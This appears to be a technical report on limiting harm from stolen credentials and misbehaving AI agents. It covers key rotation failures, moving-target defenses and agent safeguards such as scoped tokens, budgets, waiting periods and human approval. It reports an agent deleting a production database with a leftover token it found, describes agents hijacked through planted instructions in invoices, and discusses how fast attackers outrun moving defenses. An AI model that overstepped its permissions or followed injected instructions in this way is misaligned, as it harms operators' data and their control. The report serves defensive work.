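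Microsoft suspects a link with an earlier intrusion, in which the same group had access to Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. If the group stole the key then, retiring it in March 2021 as planned would have made it useless before the theft. The group might have stolen the replacement key instead, but with regular rotation that key would also have been retired by May 2023. To get around rotation, the group would have needed a way to steal new keys as Microsoft issued them.

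Microsoft's decision avoided another rotation outage but left a risk that was much harder to notice. An outage has an obvious cause and people complain within minutes, while an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it, and even the theft may go unnoticed.

### Is the procedure to blame?

Defenders of rotation can reply that all these failures came from how people carried it out. The table lists a better procedure for each failure and the extent to which automation would help.

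| Failure | Case | Better procedure | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking the replacement | Trivy | End all the intruder's access before issuing new credentials | Replaces everything quickly, if its inventory is complete |
| Provoking retaliation | TanStack malware | Disconnect infected computers before revoking | Could trigger the trap sooner |
| Breaking service | Cloudflare R2 | Confirm that production uses the new credential before deleting the old one | Enforces the right environment and the check |
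| Abandoning rotation | Microsoft | Monitor the age of active keys and fix the process after an outage | Removes the manual work that made rotation risky |

The reply is largely right. None of these cases supports keeping old credentials, and Microsoft's is a strong argument against it. But the right procedure depends on the situation. Cloudflare was right to keep the old credential working while it installed the new one, because the overlap should have prevented an outage. At Trivy, a similar overlap may have let the attacker back in. An operator who suspects an intruder has to give up the overlap and accept some disruption, and may also have to delay revocation until infected computers are offline.

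Operators have to make these choices under pressure and with incomplete information. Grafana believed it had replaced every leaked credential, and Cloudflare's engineers repeated their original mistake during the outage. Operators will therefore make some mistakes when rotating credentials, even with a good procedure.

Automation lowers that rate. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies replace signing keys automatically and often, for example monthly, and monitor the system that does it. Once someone has configured the software correctly, it names the production environment every time, and it can replace hundreds of credentials in the time a person takes to replace one.

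Automating rotation doesn't change who can read the new credentials, so an intruder on a build machine or a misbehaving agent will still receive each one. The rotation software also needs broad permissions, which makes it a valuable target, as aqua-bot was at Aqua. Software that automatically revokes any token it finds in public could have triggered the TanStack trap before anyone had read the warning.

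Frequent replacement also gives rare errors more chances to occur. If one replacement in 10,000 fails, a credential replaced monthly will fail about once in 800 years, while one replaced every 15 minutes will fail three or four times a year. Each failure may affect only one agent for a few minutes, but a company running 1,000 agents around the clock would have almost ten a day.

An issuer failure is more serious because it affects every agent at once. Suppose an issuer is down for 67 minutes, as long as the R2 outage, and agents renew their credentials only when the old ones expire. Every agent with 15-minute or one-hour credentials would lose access before the issuer recovered, but only about 5% would with 24-hour credentials whose expiry times are evenly spread. After such an outage, an operator may lengthen credential lifetimes or add an emergency credential that never expires, which a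 misbehaving agent could find and use.

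## Do moving-target defenses stop a fast attacker?

Besides replacing secrets, an operator can use a moving-target defense, which keeps changing the system around those secrets. This can stop an attack only if the attack relies on knowledge of the system and the defender makes that knowledge out of date before the attacker can finish using it.

### Moving a program in memory

The most widely used moving-target defense is address space layout randomisation (ASLR). Many attacks make a running program jump to code that is useful to the attacker, such as a standard function that runs commands. The attacker needs that code's address in memory. Before ASLR, the address was the same on every computer running the same version of the program, so attackers could look it up on their own copy. With ASLR, the operating system shifts the program's code and data by a random distance each time the program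 starts. An attack aimed at the old address usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it.

Ordinary ASLR moves a program in memory only at startup, so a server's layout may stay the same for months. A full moving-target defense would move the program repeatedly while it runs, or restart it often. Other moving-target defenses change a server's network address, the route that traffic takes to reach it, or the machine and operating system it runs on.

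*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, by Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, examines what repeatedly changing a program's memory layout adds to randomizing it once. It distinguishes five classes of attack, and the repeated changes add nothing against two of them. A circumvention attack does not depend on anything that moves. For example, an attacker who types database commands into a badly written web form exploits the program's logic, which is the same wherever the program sits in memory. A deputy attack gets the program to do the attacker's work. The program must be able to find its own functions after every move, and an attacker who can misuse this ability never has to learn the layout.

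In a probing attack, the attacker sends a request that reveals the layout, for instance by making the server return part of its own memory, and then uses the response to build an exploit. Changing the layout helps only if it happens between these two steps. Software can build the exploit automatically, so the gap may be as short as two network round trips. Evans and colleagues think changing the layout that often would add too much overhead for most services.

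The other two classes are brute force, where the attacker tries one layout after another, and incremental attacks, where the attacker learns the layout piece by piece. Moving the target gives a small, easily calculated benefit against brute force and a potentially very large one against incremental attacks.

### Guessing the whole layout

Suppose a program has N equally likely layouts and the attacker can test one with each guess. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker never needs to repeat a wrong guess and can work through a list of all N layouts. The correct layout is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so finding it takes (N + 1)/2 guesses on average.

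If the defender picks a new layout after every guess, failed guesses don't help the attacker with the next one. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/N, so the attacker needs N guesses on average, less than twice as many as against a fixed layout. Moving more often than that doesn't help the defender further.

One early version of ASLR for 32-bit Linux had only 65,536 possible positions for the code that attackers wanted. An attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average if the layout is fixed, and 65,536 if it changes after every guess. After 32,768 guesses, the attacker has a 50% chance of having succeeded against the fixed layout and about a 39% chance against the changing one (1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^32,768).

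Evans and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack on a web server with this protection took 216 seconds on average. Moving the layout constantly would have extended that to about seven minutes. Adding possible positions slows the attack far more. *On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) reports that 64-bit Linux has 2²⁸ positions for the same part of memory, 4,096 times as many as in the experiment. At the same pace, the attack would take about ten days even if the layout never moved.

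### Learning it piece by piece

Having many possible keys may not protect a program if an attacker can guess the key one piece at a time. Some defenses scramble a program's instructions with a secret key, so that code injected without the key turns into nonsense. A four-byte key has about 4.3 billion possible values. But if the attacker can tell when one byte is right, each byte takes at most 256 guesses, so the whole key takes at most 1,024 guesses and about 514 on average.

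Each time the key changes, the attacker has to start again, so they must find all four bytes between two changes. Evans and colleagues calculate that changing the key after every four guesses makes success extremely unlikely, while changing it after every 50 or 100 leaves a persistent attacker very likely to succeed. They also report that software can change such a key every 100 milliseconds with an average slowdown of 14%.

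In this model, a moving defense can hold off a slow attacker but barely delay a fast one. At 150 guesses a second, roughly the pace of the 216-second attack, an attacker would find a fixed key in 3.4 seconds on average. If the key changed every 100 milliseconds, the attacker would get only 15 guesses at each key and would need about three and a half days. At 1,500 guesses a second, the attacker would get 150 guesses at each key and would need about 21 seconds. Guessing ten times faster shortens the attack by a factor of almost 15,000.

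### Changing addresses and routes

Network experiments show the same dependence on speed. In *Analysis of Concurrent Moving Target Defenses*, Connell, Pham and Philip (2018) set up a server that changed its network address at random moments. An automated attacker took 28 seconds to scan the network for a promising machine, identify its web software and launch an exploit. They ran 500 trials at each setting.

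| Average time between address changes | Attacks that succeeded | Share of time the service was available |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 100% | 100% |
| 120 seconds | 78% | 92% |
| 60 seconds | 64% | 82% |
| 30 seconds | 40% | 74% |

Each change took the server offline for almost ten seconds, which is why availability fell so much. Connell and colleagues model the attacker's chance of success as e^(−t/μ) × A, where t is the length of the attack, μ is the average time between changes and A is the availability. With changes every 30 seconds, the formula gives 30% for the 28-second attack, below the measured 40%. For an attack ten times faster, it gives 69%. Most of that attacker's failures would happen because the server was offline, and legitimate users couldn't reach it then either.

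The same experiment also switched the server between three web programs, only one of which was vulnerable. This cut the attacker's success rate to between 12% and 21%, but most of the improvement came from running the vulnerable program only a third of the time. When six machines each used this defense and switched every 20 seconds on average, the attacker still broke into at least one of them in 63% of trials.

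Scheduled movement may not be possible where connections have to stay open. *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Network* (2026) notes that each scheduled change to the network would cut off electric cars' charging sessions, just as the attack it studies does. It proposes changing the network only in response to signs of an attack, but the defense then depends on detection.

*MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) avoids interruptions by changing only the route between machines. It calculates that three scripted attacks succeed 4% to 20% of the time when the route changes every ten seconds, and 54% to 73% when it changes every 30 seconds. The formula, much like the window model, assumes that the attacker needs three seconds to scout a route and five to exploit it. That leaves a 20% chance of finishing within a ten-second interval, or 4% for an attack that has to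 do this twice.

If the attacker needs only two seconds to scout and three to exploit, the 4% success rate rises to 25%. For an attacker who starts with valid stolen credentials, the same increase in speed raises the success rate from 16% to 49%. The attacker can also try again after a failure. Farhad and colleagues estimate that the attack with a 4% success rate would take 311 seconds on average with repeated scouting, compared with 63 seconds on a static network. The defense therefore gives the operator about four more minutes, which helps only if a person or an automated system is ready to respond.

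### Switching between operating systems

Movement can also make an attack more likely to succeed. In a 2014 testbed study, *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, Okhravi, Riordan and Carter ran an application that moved between five platforms (machines with different operating systems), staying 40 to 60 seconds on each. They used two real exploits. One worked on one platform, the other worked on two more, and the remaining two resisted both.

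In each 15-minute trial, the exploits arrived at random times and hit every machine in the pool at once. A compromised machine stayed compromised. To succeed, the attacker had to control whichever machine was running the application, without a break, for a required time. The researchers ran 300 trials for each configuration, with pools of one to five platforms.

Larger pools were safer when the attacker needed more than 120 seconds of control, as one would expect, but they made the attacker more successful when it needed between 60 and 120 seconds. The researchers found the results so counter-intuitive that they first suspected a mistake.

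The study's assumptions explain this reversal. Suppose the exploits have already compromised all three vulnerable platforms. A pool of two, chosen at random from the five, has a 30% chance of containing only vulnerable platforms, in which case the attacker never loses control. In a pool of all five, the application always reaches a safe platform eventually, but it often visits two vulnerable ones in a row first. The table gives the share of time the application spends in runs of vulnerable platforms that last at least as long as the attacker needs.

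| Vulnerable platforms the attacker needs in a row | Pool of two | Pool of three | Pool of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 30% | 23% | 19% |

The measured shares were lower, partly because the exploits arrived partway through the trials, but the researchers' simulation of the same process closely matched their measurements.

An attacker who needs control only for a moment has an even greater advantage, because one vulnerable platform anywhere in the pool is enough. The chance that the pool contains one is 60% with a single platform, 90% with two and 100% with three or more. Switching between platforms can therefore raise this attacker's chance of success. Okhravi and colleagues conclude that these defenses can be "detrimental for short-period attacks with instantaneous gains", such as malware that does irreversible damage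 to a control system. But they compared pools of different sizes, not different switching speeds, so the harm they found comes from adding platforms that the attacker can exploit. Adding platforms does less harm if the operator's only platform is already vulnerable.

Okhravi and colleagues also tested wiping each idle machine before using it again. This reduced the attacker's success to zero for any goal that took longer than 60 seconds, the longest stay on one machine, even when the attacker kept repeating the exploit. Shorter attacks could still succeed, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

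In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of an intruder who wants to stay hidden. More configurations make the intruder more likely to have an exploit for at least one, but they also force the intruder to break in again more often, with a risk of detection each time. Suppose the intruder has a 10% chance of having an exploit for any given configuration, the defender detects 2% of break-ins, and the system changes configuration every hour. Under their formula, an eight-hour operation succeeds 9% of the time with one configuration and 29% of the time with ten. The defender needs 29 configurations to do as well as with one. For a one-hour operation, the defender needs about 230, because a fast intruder rarely has to break in again.

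### Learning and striking between two moves

Hobson and colleagues set three requirements for an effective moving defense, which help explain these failures. Coverage means everything the attacker could use must move, and the parts that stay still must not reveal where the rest is. Unpredictability means there are too many possible positions to guess. Timeliness means the system moves after the attacker observes it and before the attacker can act on the observation.

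Common versions of ASLR have fallen short on coverage, unpredictability and timeliness. Some programs' main code stays at a fixed address because developers did not turn on the option to move it. Linux loads a program's shared libraries at fixed distances from one another, so an attacker who finds one can predict the positions of the others. ASLR chooses the layout when the program starts, but leaks happen while it runs. Hobson and colleagues call this lack of timeliness the greatest flaw they have seen in existing moving defenses.

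Attackers have automated the step from leak to attack. *Moving Targets vs. Moving Adversaries* (Sadeghi, 2017) describes just-in-time code reuse, a technique that assembles an attack on the spot from code already in the program's memory. A single leaked address can be enough to defeat even a defense that shuffles the program in very small pieces, because the attacker reads the current layout and uses it before it changes.

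Moving more often gives limited protection against a fast attacker. Suppose a network changes every ten seconds. A person who takes a minute to read the results of a scan will always be working from outdated information, but if a script acts on the results within a second, the network will change during that second only 10% of the time. The system may also reveal its new state as soon as it moves. Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026) point out in *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* that moving defenses assume attackers cannot identify the active configuration from response times and similar clues, and that researchers had not quantified this assumption for a whole pool of configurations.

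### A hijacked agent doesn't need the layout

A hijacked agent resembles the deputy in Evans and colleagues' classification. In the earlier example, an agent reads invoices and drafts payments. Suppose its operator moves the storage service to a new address every ten seconds and to a different operating system every minute. For the agent to do its job, its runtime has to find the service after every move. An attacker who has hidden instructions in an invoice therefore doesn't need to know where the service is. The model generates a request to read a folder, the runtime looks up the current address, and the service returns the files.

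This defense lacks what Hobson and colleagues call coverage, because the agent's permission never changes. The operator could also keep changing the names of the agent's tools or the format of its requests, but would have to tell the model about each change to keep it working, so the hijacked model would have the new details too.

One of Farhad and colleagues' scripted attacks partly resembles a hijacked agent. The attacker gets a web server to send requests to an internal machine over a connection the server already has. When the route changed every ten seconds, this attack succeeded 20% of the time by their formula, five times as often as the attack that had to find its own way through the network. A hijacked agent has even less to discover, because its runtime already has working connections to all its tools.

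The same is true of a misaligned agent that misuses only the tools its operator gave it. Moving the targets helps more once an agent leaves its assigned environment and has to explore. Some of the earlier leads that the Hugging Face attacker returned to would have stopped working if addresses had kept changing. The attacker averaged one action every 22 seconds, so addresses that changed every ten seconds would often have changed between a scan and the action that followed. But a coding agent can put the scan and the exploit into one script, which removes most of that delay.

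### Few tests with AI agents

There is little evidence about how AI attackers cope with moving defenses. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a critical gap in understanding how autonomous agents perform when defenses change and respond. Farhad and colleagues tested attackers that followed fixed scripts, and Connell and colleagues ran their experiment before language models were used to run attacks.

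The closest test is in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which compares an AI attacker's performance in static practice networks with its performance in networks that other AI agents, including defenders, keep changing. Those agents can choose what to change, but a defense that moves on a schedule makes its changes without knowing what the attacker is doing. The comparison therefore can't establish how well a scheduled defense would work.

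The lack of evidence matters because AI agents already carry out real intrusions. *BlueSTAR* (2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which an AI system did 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 targets and people took part at only four to six decision points. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that people are too slow to run these defenses, which often have to change within seconds to stay ahead of an attacker, and suggests having AI agents run them. Such an agent would need permission to reconfigure the systems it protects, so it could do a lot of harm if it misbehaved.

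*ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the agents themselves. A controller regularly destroys the containers in which AI services run and starts new ones. Each restart changes the service's network address and clears its memory, along with anything an intruder left there. The paper acknowledges that an intruder could take data before the next restart, and that very frequent restarts could hide an intruder who keeps breaking into the new containers.

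By default, ADA restarts each container from the original image and leaves permanent storage unchanged. A restart, like ending an agent's session, would therefore not remove a hijacking saved in permanent storage or change a misaligned model.

Another moving-target defense varies the structure of the prompt. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) randomises how an agent combines its instructions with outside data, so that an attacker writing malicious text can't predict that structure. It reports blocking over 98% of injection attacks across the models tested. This is more promising than changing network addresses, because it tries to prevent the hijacking itself, and the attacker often has to write the text without seeing the prompt.

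The 98% figure may not hold against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested other defenses against prompt injection and found that testing with fixed, hand-written attacks often greatly overstates their effectiveness. Newly generated attacks had higher success rates against many of the defenses, often by a wide margin. Randomising the prompt may also fail against a circumvention attack, in which malicious text gets the model to comply without imitating the prompt's structure. It also doesn't protect against a misaligned agent, which misbehaves without any malicious text.

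## What limits damage inside the window?

An agent that makes ten calls a second can make 9,000 calls with a credential that lasts 15 minutes. If the credential also has a budget of 50 calls, the service refuses the 51st, five seconds after the agent starts. Expiry alone would impose the same cap only if the credential lasted five seconds. Neither limit helps if the agent's first call deletes the company's only database. A rule that holds every deletion for 48 hours would help, because someone could cancel the deletion during that time.

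Operators can also limit the damage an agent does while its credential is still valid by narrowing the credential's scope, making it work only once, asking a person to approve risky actions, or keeping backups where the agent can't reach them.

### Narrower scope

Scope can limit where a credential works and what it can do there. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, already let customers limit where a token worked. Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says a token could cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, down to a single environment such as staging. The agent found a token of the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than it needed.

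A token limited to staging would have protected the production database, but the agent could presumably still have used it to delete everything in staging. Preventing that would require a token that also limited which actions the agent could take. For software publishing, Datadog Security Labs draws the same contrast between a token that can publish anything its owner can and one that can "publish this one package, this one time".

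The best recent measurement is in *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026). Its system, AgentCap, checks each call before it reaches a tool. The task must permit the call, and the agent must have completed any required earlier steps. The agent also can't hold certain permissions together, such as reading sensitive data and writing to outsiders. For sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, AgentCap checks that the value appears in a trusted source and not only in text an attacker could have written. If the call passes, AgentCap issues a token for that action. In the paper's banking example, the token lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment.

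The researchers tested AgentCap on two standard benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent.

| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
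| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The tokens' short lifetime probably did little to limit the damage. In a separate scenario, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while a simpler system with only a token lifetime and a call budget let eight calls through before the budget ran out.

These results may overstate how well AgentCap works. The researchers wrote its rules after reading the benchmarks' tool and task descriptions, ran each test once, and did not test it against attackers who adapt to the defense. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o needed no tool, because the attacker only wanted the agent to write something false or harmful. Others used details that the rules didn't cover. A misaligned agent could also misuse a payment that the rules allow.

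How much narrow scope reduces task completion depends heavily on the rules. Progent, a rival system in which a model writes the rules for each task, completed 68% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 78% for AgentCap. It often blocked legitimate values that its rules didn't cover. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports a wider range. Its own system, SEAgent, completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while another design, IsolateGPT, lost up to 34%. Rules can also contradict each other. AgentCap's checking tool found a customer-service policy under which no agent could delete a customer, because the policy required a permission for deletion but also prohibited combining the two.

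### Permission for one named action

A single-use permission allows one specific action, and the service marks the permission as used when the agent takes that action. An agent with permission to pay a particular supplier $400 can't pay anyone else, and can't pay that supplier twice. Expiry then matters only for unused permissions.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that an early version of its system blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse an approval. Once each approval worked only once, the system blocked them all. The complete system cut the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% across a set of prepared test cases, but it also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Much of the protection came from a sandbox that limited what the agent's commands could reach. Without it, the attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time.

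Computers can issue and check single-use permissions quickly. AgentCap took about 0.07 milliseconds to issue a token and 0.08 milliseconds to check it. But like automatic renewal, single-use permissions barely restrict an agent if the issuer grants every request.

### Budgets

A budget of 50 calls reduces the 9,000 calls in the opening example by 99.4%, provided the count covers the whole job. If the budget resets whenever the runtime renews the credential, an eight-hour job can make 1,600 calls with 15-minute credentials and 24,000 with one-minute credentials, so a shorter expiry would allow more calls. Delegation can also multiply the budget, because an agent with 50 calls could give ten sub-agents 50 each unless they all draw on one shared count.

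The budget also has to limit the right quantity. The intruder who stole Cloudflare's support cases took them in one bulk export, which a limit on records could have stopped partway but a limit on calls would have done little to prevent. Three days earlier, the intruder had asked Salesforce for the account's usage limits. Cloudflare believes this revealed how much the intruder could do without attracting attention. An agent that can read its own budget can likewise stay just below it.

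Legitimate jobs vary in how many calls they need, so operators have to set budgets above the usual number. If most jobs take 20 calls but some take 50, a budget of 50 leaves a misbehaving agent 30 spare calls on a typical job. A tighter budget would stop some legitimate jobs halfway, perhaps after the agent has changed one record but not the matching one.

### Waiting periods, and what Railway changed

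With a waiting period, the service accepts a destructive request but waits before carrying it out. When a Railway customer deletes a storage volume that holds data, Railway schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the customer a link to cancel it.

Railway had built this safeguard before the PocketOS incident, but only for people who used its dashboard. Programs that called its API, the interface for software, could delete a volume immediately. Another customer lost data this way on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window didn't apply to the API.

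Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab says Railway delayed the deletion of backups too. In November, according to *Changelog #0315* (2026), Railway let workspace administrators see and revoke every workspace token. Previously, only a token's creator could do so, which made forgotten tokens hard to find.

The delay has inconvenienced some customers. One couldn't redeploy a service because the old volume still counted towards a storage limit, according to *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw the volumes still listed, assumed the deletions had failed and kept repeating them.

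npm, the JavaScript registry that distributed TanStack's packages, introduced a much shorter wait in July 2026. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) explains that npm now scans each new release before anyone can install it, which typically takes about five minutes. A person would rarely notice a malicious release that fast, so this wait protects users only if the scanner recognises the malware.

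A longer wait gives people more time to notice an unwanted deletion. Suppose discovery takes 12 hours on average, with the same chance in every hour until it happens. A one-hour wait would end before the discovery 92% of the time, and a 48-hour wait only 2% of the time.

A waiting period fails if the agent has another way to do the same damage. At PocketOS, the API gave the agent one. Even with Railway's fix, an agent that can log in to a database could erase the tables inside it without deleting the volume. An agent with access to the owner's email could delete the warning. Waiting periods also don't protect information that an agent has already read.

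### Human approval

In May 2026, eleven days after the TanStack attack, npm made another safeguard generally available. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes how a project can choose to hold each release in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Approval is required even if an automated build submitted the release with a valid short-lived token, as happened at TanStack. The security researcher Adnan Khan urged every npm publisher to turn it on, though InfoQ (2026) also quotes a commenter who called it "a band aid".

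Approval suits releases because they are fairly rare and a maintainer knows which ones to expect, but coding agents may ask for permission dozens of times in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in place of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

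The testers added very little to the automatic check, catching only six commands that auto mode had missed. Using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these figures, and testers with no project of their own at stake may be less careful than real users. But the fatigue also appears outside Anthropic's experiment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of human review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

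Asking less often doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants judged every action. Others first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

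The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but participants who used them blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, while those who judged every action blocked about 60%. The participants with standing rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133. The people in Yan's study did much better overall than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because bad requests were common and the session was short.

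People seem to think harder about whole plans than about single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must reflect disagreements about how to do the work rather than about safety. Each prompt could also show whether the action is reversible, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests. Reviewers could then save their attention for the few actions that aren't.

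The approval step has to be outside the model's control. Jing instructed three models to require approval before any dangerous operation, then asked them to judge a set of cases. They permitted 78% of the dangerous operations, and one model treated "please execute this" as approval.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup protects against a destructive agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it, as with the off-site copies that saved PocketOS's data. An operator can get similar protection by sending backups to a separate account that accepts new copies from the agent's system but blocks all deletion of old ones.

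Backups take up storage and don't include anything that changed since the last copy. If an agent destroys data at a random moment, the operator loses an average of 12 hours of work with daily backups and 30 minutes with hourly ones. Restoring the data also takes time, during which customers may have no service. An agent that slowly alters records is harder to recover from, because new backups contain the altered records too. The operator then needs copies from before the changes began, and a way to identify them.

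### The incidents compared

The table shows how five measures would probably have changed the harm in seven incidents. The marks are untested judgements made with hindsight. They are based on three assumptions: credentials expire after an hour (or a month for Microsoft's signing key), deletions, releases and bulk exports are delayed until 48 hours after the owner is notified, and owners revoke credentials as soon as they know of a problem.

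| Incident | Shorter expiry | Narrower scope | Single use | Waiting period | Faster revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Prevented: the leftover token would probably have expired | Prevented: a token for web domains could not delete a volume | Prevented: the domain work would have used it up | Reduced: a short outage, then an undo | No effect: one call did the damage |
| TanStack | No effect: the attacker took a live token from a running job | Reduced: each token would have covered fewer packages | Reduced: one release per token, but the build could request more | Prevented: maintainers could have cancelled releases they didn't recognise | No effect: the publishing ended before anyone noticed |
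| Hugging Face | Reduced: old stolen keys would have failed, but the agent could steal new ones | Reduced: each stolen credential would have opened less | Reduced: some copied tokens would already have been spent | No effect: the agent copied data and destroyed nothing | No effect: the main delay was in noticing |
| Salesloft Drift, at Cloudflare | Prevented: the stolen token was probably weeks old, if the thief could not renew it | Reduced: a chatbot probably didn't need every support case | Prevented: Drift would have used the token first, if the thief could not get another | Reduced: only if Cloudflare had acted on the notice | No effect: Salesloft learned of the problem too late |
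| Trivy, second attack | Reduced: overlooked credentials would have expired, but the attacker may have read new ones | Reduced: the stolen account worked across many projects | Reduced: one token could not have made every change | Prevented: Aqua responded within about three hours | Reduced: the attacker would have had less time to read new secrets |
| Grafana Labs | Prevented: the first misuse came 60 hours after the leak | Reduced: the thief could have copied fewer repositories | Prevented: Grafana's own software would probably have used it first | No effect: copying code takes effect at once | No effect: Grafana did not know it had missed a credential |
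| Microsoft signing key | Prevented: if the theft dates from 2021, the key would have expired | Reduced: business mailboxes would have been safe, but not personal ones | No effect: a signing key can create new tokens | No effect: reading email leaves nothing to cancel | Reduced: Microsoft took nine days to invalidate the key |

Shorter expiry does well here because most of these incidents involved old credentials that someone had stolen or found. None involved an agent that did its main damage with a credential its operator had just issued to it. The closest comparison to that case is TanStack, where expiry would have had no effect.

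Narrower scope would have helped in every incident, but it benefits more from hindsight than the other measures do. It is easy to see after an attack which permission a credential didn't need, but an operator has to predict this in advance, for an agent that is useful partly because it decides for itself how to do a task.

A waiting period depends heavily on someone reading the notice. At Cloudflare, the bulk export began on 17 August, so a 48-hour hold would have ended on 19 August, a day before Salesloft cut off Drift's access.

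### Combining the measures with expiry

A waiting period of length W increases the time to harm from h to h + W. At PocketOS, a 48-hour wait would have increased it from nine seconds to 48 hours and nine seconds, far longer than any credential lifetime that AWS recommends for agents. A credential with one of those lifetimes would expire during the wait, but this would stop the deletion only if the service checked for valid authority again when the wait ended.

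If the issuer keeps renewing a 15-minute credential, it does so 192 times during a 48-hour wait before a deletion. Even a weak check at each renewal gives the issuer many chances to catch the agent, unless the check misses the same misuse every time.

The wait can also give someone time to notice and cancel a harmful request, whether or not the credential expires. If someone notices the request after a time d and needs a further time c to cancel it, the harm is prevented whenever d + c is less than W. The operator has to cancel the pending deletion itself, because revoking the credential isn't enough.

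A call budget complements expiry because it can stop a fast agent long before its credential expires. An agent that makes r calls a minute uses up a budget of B calls in B/r minutes, and the first limit it reaches stops it. At ten calls a second, a budget of 50 runs out after five seconds, so cutting the credential's lifetime from an hour to 15 minutes makes no difference. At one call a minute, the same budget would last 50 minutes. A 15-minute credential that nobody renews would then stop the agent after 15 calls, while a one-hour credential would let it make all 50.
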